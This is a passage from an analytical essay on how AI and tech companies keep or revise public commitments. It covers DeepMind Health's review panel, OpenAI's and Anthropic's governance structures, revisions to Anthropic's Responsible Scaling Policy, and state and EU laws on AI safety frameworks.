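This was in some ways better than PwC's work at Facebook, because the panel decided what to investigate and anyone could read its conclusions. But it could only make recommendations. DeepMind also kept control of the membership. In 2018 the panel asked for members to be paid, because people without a generous employer could not spare the time. The two sides agreed on £6,157 a year and agreed that Suleyman, DeepMind's head of applied AI, would have the final say on new members.

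In its second report, published that June, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked what "never be connected" meant. DeepMind's research on breast scans was going to use Google's cloud service, so some people might think DeepMind was already breaking the promise. The panel saw nothing sinister in this, since many large companies use the same service for its security, but it wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what the promise ruled out.

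The panel also asked what would happen to the promises if somebody else took charge. DeepMind Health had gone further than the law required, but a new chief executive or an instruction from Google's parent company, Alphabet, might end that. The panel recommended that DeepMind look for ways to make its public commitments reliable, "even where they are not legally binding", if either happened.

### Google takes over the team

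On 13 November 2018, five months after receiving this advice, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) presented the move as a chance to bring the app to nurses and doctors everywhere. They wrote that patient data "remains under our partners' strict control", referring to the hospitals.

The move also ended the panel. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that DeepMind considered the panel too focused on the UK and "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. Medical Device Network reported that Google had announced no plan to create a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done. The following April, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* cited a Wall Street Journal report that members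 had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. If that is right, the arrangement was less open than the panel's first report had suggested.

Privacy campaigners said DeepMind had broken its word. Julia Powles, an academic who had studied the Royal Free deal, complained that "for two years they've made PR statements that promised this wouldn't happen" (quoted in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*).

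Dominic King, the former surgeon who led the Streams team, replied that the contracts had not moved to Google "at this stage" and would not move without the hospitals' consent. He told Digital Health that the data belonged to the hospitals and that his team processed it only on their instructions. The Royal Free gave the same assurance. Huppert, who had left the panel by then, was also confident that the hospitals would keep control.

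King's reply was accurate but did not address Powles's complaint. The contracts determined who could decide how to use the records, but Suleyman had promised that the records would stay away from Google, whoever made those decisions.

### What became of the contracts, the data and the app

Ten months later, five hospital groups, including the Royal Free, had transferred their data agreements to Google, according to Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019). A sixth, Yeovil District Hospital, did not transfer its agreement. ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* (2018) reported that Yeovil had decided it did not need Streams.

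From then on, a Google business was processing the records. On an ordinary reading, the data was now connected to a Google service, so the pledge had lasted about three years. On a narrower reading, Suleyman had ruled out only combining medical records with people's Google accounts or using them in Google's other products. There is no public evidence that Google did either. Royal Free London said the ICO had told the hospitals in July 2019, before the contracts moved, that it had no outstanding concerns about Streams.

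Google decided to close Streams in 2021, after nearly all the hospitals had reportedly stopped using it, according to Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*. University College London Hospitals said that Google had deleted all the data it held when their project ended. Imperial College Healthcare, which stopped using Streams in July 2021, said deletion was under way, according to All Global News' *Google Shutters Streams UK Clinician Support App*. The Royal Free stopped using the app's kidney alerts around November 2019 and the rest of the app by 31 January 2023. These accounts come from the hospitals and court papers, and no independent check of the deletions seems to be public.

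Patients had little success enforcing anything themselves. Andrew Prismall, who had been treated at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed the next year. Every member of the group needed a realistic claim for this kind of lawsuit to proceed, so the judges had to consider the weakest imaginable one, such as that of a patient who made a brief hospital visit and told other people about it. Sharp and the other appeal judges stressed that they were not deciding whether individual patients had good claims, but few people will pay a lawyer to find out whether they have one.

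### What the contracts protected and what the panel protected

| Protection | Source | After the move to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals decide how patient data is used | Contracts and data protection law | Continued |
| A hospital can refuse to transfer its contract | Contracts | Five groups agreed and Yeovil did not |
| Data is deleted when the work ends | Contracts and data protection law | One group reported deletion complete and another reported it under way |
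| Outsiders see the full contracts and publish their views | Review panel | Ended |
| The public can read the contracts | DeepMind's own policy, with the panel's encouragement | No plan to continue |
| Data is never connected to Google services | Public pledge | Google Health began processing the data in 2019 |

The contracts' protections survived because the hospitals were parties to the contracts, and Google had to ask them before taking the contracts over. Patients still depended on the hospitals' judgment. The Royal Free, which had broken the law by supplying too much data, later agreed to let Google take over its contract.

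The panel was better placed to speak for the public, and in June 2018 it identified the weakness that mattered in November. However, it could only publish its findings. DeepMind may not have been able to do much either, since a company cannot easily bind its sole owner. But DeepMind could have asked hospitals to add a contract clause prohibiting any transfer to another Alphabet company. The European Commission imposed a similar restriction two years later when it required Google to keep Fitbit's data away from its advertising business.

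### OpenAI's board removes its chief executive

DeepMind Health's panel advised the company from outside, while OpenAI put the people responsible for its mission in charge of the company. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. It needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive.

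The board used that power on 17 November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. He returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

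On paper, the board had nearly everything that DeepMind's panel lacked. But it could not make the staff stay, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. The board had also depended on Altman for information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

The evidence is mixed on whether safety lost to money in this episode, as people often say. A law firm that reviewed the firing concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors may have thought that a chief executive they could not trust was himself a safety problem. Either way, other boards now know that a decision like this can fail within a week if employees and investors both oppose it.

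### The attorneys general and the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit would have received shares in the new company but lost control of it. This would have made OpenAI more attractive to investors, who disliked the cap on their returns and the unusual board.

OpenAI could not do this entirely on its own. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court to stop one from giving away its assets or abandoning its purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it was based, had authority over it. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

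The two officials allowed a revised plan to go ahead in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The cap on investors' returns disappeared. In exchange, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- When the directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
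- A safety committee that belongs to the Foundation can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to how it governs itself.

The condition on safety decisions is stronger than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to weigh its purpose against profit.

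Sharing almost all its directors with the company weakened the Foundation's oversight. When the restructuring took effect, only the chair of the safety committee sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI agreed to have at least two such directors within a year, but most of the people supposed to supervise the company would still also be running it. The non-profit that bought 23andMe has a similar problem because it forms the privacy board meant to oversee it.

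The safety committee is not publicly known to have halted a release, but the attorneys general got OpenAI to give up a plan that its investors wanted and its own board had not stopped. OpenAI was also under pressure from Elon Musk, who was suing over the plan, and from former employees, who were campaigning against it. But unlike the former employees, the attorneys general could have sued OpenAI on the public's behalf. They also acted before the change took effect, unlike the FTC in the WhatsApp case.

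### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and the purpose in its charter is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for giving that purpose too little weight, so someone without that stake who fears that a model is unsafe cannot bring such a suit.

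Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law permits directors of a public benefit corporation to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust with five seats for people who have no financial stake in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026 there were four trustees: Neil Shah, a global health specialist who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; Richard Fontaine, a security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

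The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It can also stop some of the company's decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article that called the trust opaque. The trust agreement was still not public in early October, so outsiders could not check the limits of this power.

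The trust did not have a working majority at the time, because one of its four board seats was empty. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out from the company's certificate of incorporation that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken a tie between the three directors chosen by the trust and the other three.

It is harder to establish who can abolish the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that the trustees could amend its terms together with the shareholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could also amend the terms without the trustees, which the account calls "a kind of failsafe" against them. The required majority would grow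 as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this could make the trust worthless. Anthropic had not published the size of the majority or shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. A failsafe is a sensible precaution against five trustees who behave badly. But the trust is meant to resist shareholders, and it can't if they can easily remove it, so the size of the majority matters a great deal.

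### What the share offering changed

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Before that, it had to describe its governance in a filing with the US securities regulator, and investors can sue over false statements in such filings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of them was for sale.

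| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total vote on general matters |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A vote on a few matters |

Outside investors have little say over how Anthropic is run. The founders' votes let them choose the three directors the trust does not. If the founders cannot agree, their votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

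The same summary describes a check on the trust's power over one of its four directors. If the trust wants to appoint that director, or remove them without accusing them of misconduct, a committee of the board can object and let the employees vote on it. This matters because the trust and the founders can each fill three of the seven seats without asking anyone, and the employees may get to decide the seventh.

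Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thought the founders would largely run Anthropic until enough of them left, and that the trust would run it after that. He also thought the trust looked designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Employees might use their vote to support a cautious trustee against ambitious management, since many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI. But OpenAI's employees also worked for an organisation with a mission to benefit humanity, and in 2023 almost all of them sided with the chief executive. Employees who own shares also stand to lose money when their company holds back a product.

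The structure gives much better protection against a sale than WhatsApp's users had. A bidder could buy every share on the stock market and still not have half the votes. The structure also deals with the founders' departure, which the DeepMind panel had asked about and DeepMind never resolved. It offers less protection if the founders change their minds while they are still there, perhaps because a competitor is gaining on them.

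### How often these bodies have said no

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can see | What it can block | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's users | Nobody, since every user could vote | What Facebook published | Changes to the terms, if over 30% voted | Facebook, once turnout fell short |
| DeepMind Health's panel | DeepMind | Full contracts, systems and staff, though members reportedly questioned their access | Nothing | DeepMind |
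| OpenAI Foundation | Its existing directors | What the company's directors see, since most sit on both boards | Model releases, through its safety committee | Its own directors, with notice to the attorneys general |
| Anthropic's trust | Its existing trustees | Not fully public | Some company decisions, and indirectly anything a board majority can stop | A large majority of shareholders, under the terms described in 2023 |

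Facebook's users voted against the company twice and lost both times. DeepMind's panel criticised the company in public but could do nothing more. OpenAI's board removed a chief executive whom investors wanted to keep, but had to reinstate him within days.

Nobody has publicly reported a case in which Anthropic's trust blocked a decision or removed a director. The trust already existed in 2026, when Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause the development of dangerous models. The trustees have not said publicly whether they objected.

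The trust may still have influence. It may choose directors who are likely to be careful, or managers may drop an idea because they expect the board to refuse. Anthropic would have no reason to announce either, so people outside the company can't tell whether the trust has this kind of influence or none. They may not find out until a trustee resigns in protest or a director loses a seat.

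## AI labs' safety pledges and the laws that now bind them

In September 2023 Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework in which it promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The pledge was the first of its kind, and Anthropic weakened it in 2026. Since 2023, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. California now requires the largest labs to publish one and follow it, New York will do so from January 2027, and the EU has its own rules, but labs can still rewrite their frameworks.

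### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic built its policy on rules that required stricter safeguards if a model became able to do something especially dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 required better protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 mostly undefined.

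In the most important sentence of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards were not ready in time. The summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

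Anthropic could always amend its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its board of directors had to approve a change after consulting the company's trust, and Anthropic had to publish the new text. In later versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The trust can give its opinion but cannot block a change, and nobody outside the company has to agree. Google, by contrast, needs the European Commission's permission to change the conditions of its Fitbit acquisition.

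Anthropic's policy also had an exception in a footnote, which in 2023 applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a malicious developer racing towards a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version of the policy, from October 2024. This version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

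For more than two years Anthropic mostly did what the policy required. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including automated filters that block dangerous questions about biology. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several first-year lapses that it found in its own review. For instance, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

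Anthropic also cut back the policy. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it changed the ASL-3 security requirement to no longer cover theft by any sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but the company loosened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

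### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole text with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft by a hostile state | Anthropic's own duty at higher levels | Recommendation for the whole industry |
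| A model that could replace a junior AI researcher | Anthropic must show how it has dealt with the risk | Threshold removed |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept |
| Responsible Scaling Officer and channels for staff to report violations | Required | Kept |
| Public account of overall risk | None in this form | A risk report every three to six months |
| Safety goals | Set by level | A public roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |

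In a risk report, Anthropic has to assess how dangerous its models are and explain why the benefits justify that danger. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models pose just as much. If it decides to go ahead largely because others are creating the same risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report, though the trust has no such power over changes to the policy itself.

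Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewer sees a nearly complete copy and publishes an opinion, including on whether the cuts were reasonable. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. This is a better arrangement than PwC had at Facebook, although Anthropic still selects the reviewer.

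Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, Anthropic will match them, and will delay its own models until it does.
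- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The most likely situation is that several labs are close together and at least one of them is careless. In that case, Anthropic has no duty to wait, because it has no significant lead and not all of its competitors are safe.

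### Anthropic's reasons and GovAI's analysis

Anthropic mainly argues that one lab cannot make AI safe alone. If it paused while others carried on, it says, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advanced, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a private company. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

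The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the models were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

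Williams and Freund were critical at first and became more favourable as they studied the policy. They largely accept the argument about competitors, and they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also think the old policy discouraged Anthropic from announcing that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. In their view, openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping it and then using the exception.

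They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause attracts far more attention than publishing a long report that concludes the risk is high but worth taking. They also worry that other labs will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level.

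I find their preference for honesty persuasive, but it only justifies replacing a promise that cannot be kept. Anthropic had not yet shown that this promise was impossible to keep.

 

### A broken promise or a permitted revision?

Anthropic openly revised the pledge, much as Facebook did with the Oculus login. Anthropic had not changed hands, and it followed its own amendment procedure and published the new text with its reasons. Nobody has shown that it silently broke the old policy before the revision by training a model the policy ruled out.

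Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also somewhat reinterpreted the old promises to pause by describing them as "implied". His description has some support in the 2023 text, where Anthropic wrote that following the safety levels "implies" a commitment to pause. But "a public commitment not to train or deploy" is hard to read as merely implied.

Critics also complained that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft it, published an essay titled "RSPs are pauses done right". Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and "failed to correct that impression". Most people relied on the headline pledge, though a careful reader could have found the amendment procedure and the footnote, just as one can find the amendment clause in a privacy policy.

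Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. This is the pattern Kydland and Prescott described, in which a promise brings its benefits early and its burdens later.

In February 2026, Anthropic was getting closer to having to do the extra work it had pledged. On the 10th, it announced that its newest model did not cross the threshold for replacing a junior researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold. It had published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model anyway, so it was not simply avoiding the work.

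The change was therefore both a revision that the policy had always allowed and a reversal, because Anthropic may now do what it had promised not to do. Anthropic gave up the promise before it needed the exception for careless competitors. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen".

### Later versions and the threshold Anthropic has now met

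Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic's latest safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It lets Anthropic show the complete risk report to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic said some details had become too sensitive to share so widely. As a result, fewer people can notice if the public version is misleading, but Anthropic must now disclose every cut it makes in that version.

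Anthropic has kept the new promises that outsiders can check most easily. It published risk reports in February and August, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on unreleased models. It also met one roadmap goal almost three months early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters and compared the results with those of outsiders it pays to look for such flaws.

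METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of the August report with access to a private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that the public report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

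Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether the removal affected METR's findings. A reviewer that publicly disagrees with the company on a central question does more than PwC did in its early reports on Facebook.

On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law may therefore have contributed more to the disclosure than the policy did.

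Under the current policy, meeting the threshold leads to closer monitoring of Anthropic's own research, ambitious security projects and, if the public risk report leaves out too much, a compulsory outside review. It does not require a pause. Under version 2.2, a model at roughly this threshold would have needed security strong enough to resist theft by a state, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it could not provide that security. Anthropic dropped this pledge less than nine months before it might have applied. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic has redefined the threshold and the old rule applied to actual models.

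Anthropic then slowed down anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

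Amodei also made a new pledge that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so the company can end it without breaking its word.

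These delays show that a lab may be cautious without a promise that requires it, but that caution depends entirely on what its managers think at the time. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This resembles the promise Anthropic deleted in February, but it appears in brackets in a personal essay, with no threshold or procedure for deciding.

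### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google gave up an older promise for a similar reason. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google said it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

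On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition in AI and that democracies should lead it. When DeepMind's founders, including Hassabis, sold the lab to Google in 2014, they reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not use the lab's technology for military purposes.

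Google now promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. A weapon can meet these standards, so the new pledge permits work that the old one excluded. Google made the change openly but not prominently. It added a note to the 2018 announcement saying that it had updated its principles, but the note didn't say what had been removed.

Google's pledge lasted more than six years, but nobody outside the company could enforce it. The deception rule protects consumers, and the people a weapon might injure are usually not Google's customers. The newer laws on AI safety frameworks would not have helped much either, because they cover catastrophic risks rather than military work in general.

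### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework sets out what the company must do when a model reaches a High level of dangerous ability. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the meaning of that promise, which was still in force.

The Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without all the safeguards that this rating required. OpenAI had taken measures against users who might misuse the model for hacking, but the group said it lacked the required safeguards against the model itself deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work while they used it inside the company. If the group was right, OpenAI had also broken California's new law.

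OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these extra safeguards only when a model had both High cybersecurity ability and the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability, although it had no definitive test for it and relied on indirect evidence. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

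This is what Schelling would have expected from a party that wants room to retreat. OpenAI may have described its original intention correctly, and it disclosed its reading in the model's safety document. But a company that notices an ambiguity in its own safety rule can correct the text before the release. Critics who had read the framework did not find it ambiguous. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and tested the model. Under the new law, only California's attorney general could take the question to court.

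### How the law turns a framework into a duty

California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law requires the company to comply with its framework but largely lets it decide how strict the framework is.

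The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. This gives California something like a deception rule for AI safety that does not require finding a consumer whom the company misled.

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, close to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

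The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they have promised. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can do this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

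| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU's AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| What the lab must publish | Its framework, with limited redactions, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries where needed to deal with the risks, with full versions for the regulator |
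| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes under the code, while non-signatories must meet the Act's duties in another way |
| How it can change the framework | Publish a material change and the reason within 30 days | Much the same | Record the change and the reason, and send the new version to the regulator |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
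| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Companies that sign the code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its serious risks acceptable. Anthropic therefore has a commitment in Europe that resembles the one it removed from its own policy. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must explain them to a regulator that can demand information and, if necessary, restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

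The law may not enforce a lab's best-known promises. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses California's SB 53 in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, California probably could not punish it for failing to follow the framework that SB 53 requires. The state might still have a case if Anthropic had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risks.

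### Enforcement and the attempts to override state law

No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public, including over GPT-5.3-Codex, and New York's law has not taken effect. The European Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models, but it has had that power for only four months. The FTC settled its OkCupid case more than six years after the press exposed the company, so the lack of penalties so far is weak evidence that labs are complying.

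The state laws may not last. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Another attempt failed that December. President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the order cannot do it alone. The White House and its allies in Congress renewed their push for such an act in June 2026.

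Lotz reported at the end of November that Washington was still debating the question. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. If Congress instead replaced the state laws with a weaker national one, American labs could lose the legal duty to follow their frameworks, even if the frameworks stayed the same.

### How a lab can lawfully weaken its framework

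Suppose a lab's framework requires outside testers to spend 30 days trying to break the filters on any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A competitor releases a similar model on 1 June, when the testers have had only ten days. The lab wants to release its own model on 5 June.

If a lab releases a model before the 30 days required by its published framework have passed, without changing the framework, it breaks California's law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. But it could shorten the required period to ten days on 4 June, release the model the next day and publish the new framework by 4 July, giving competition as its reason. This appears to satisfy the law's rule on framework changes, even though the public might not learn of the weaker standard until about a month after the release. If the lab claimed in the meantime that it was still following the 30-day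 rule posted on its website, it could break the ban on misleading statements. No court has yet decided how these provisions apply together.

Even the illegal route might save the lab money. If the lab earned $10 billion a year and a 20-day delay cost it 1% of that, it would lose $100 million by waiting. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. The EU's maximum would be $300 million, so the expected fine would exceed the cost of waiting if the lab thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of paying the maximum. The EU could also object to the ten-day standard itself if that standard left the risk too high.

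California's law is therefore better at stopping companies from silently breaking their promises than from openly retreating from them. It would have made a difference at OkCupid, which kept displaying a promise it was ignoring, but little difference to Anthropic's decision in February. Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect, well within the 30 days that California allows.

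## What studies of many companies show

Anthropic's retreat and WhatsApp's don't show how often companies keep their word. Several groups of researchers have checked every entry on a list, including lists of AI labs, websites and chemical plants. None of them directly measured the most useful figure, the share of pledges that companies later broke.

### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

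Seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* assessed this using what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

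The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. With 16 companies, that made 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

One indicator concerns employees who might steal a model. The companies had promised "a robust insider threat detection program", and to pass, a company had to show publicly that it ran one for its own models or AI services. Anthropic passed because it indicated in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it had one. The researchers found no such evidence for OpenAI. Meta failed because it had stated only an intention to run one, and Nvidia and Salesforce failed because they sold insider threat detection services without saying that they used them to protect their own AI. The commitment on model weights had two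 other indicators, one on storing the weights securely and one on limiting access to staff who need it. Anthropic passed on storage and failed on access, so it scored two out of three.

The average company scored 52% overall, according to the abstract of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, though the detailed results give 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, or 83%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed the commitments less than six months before the cut-off.

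| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking or labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

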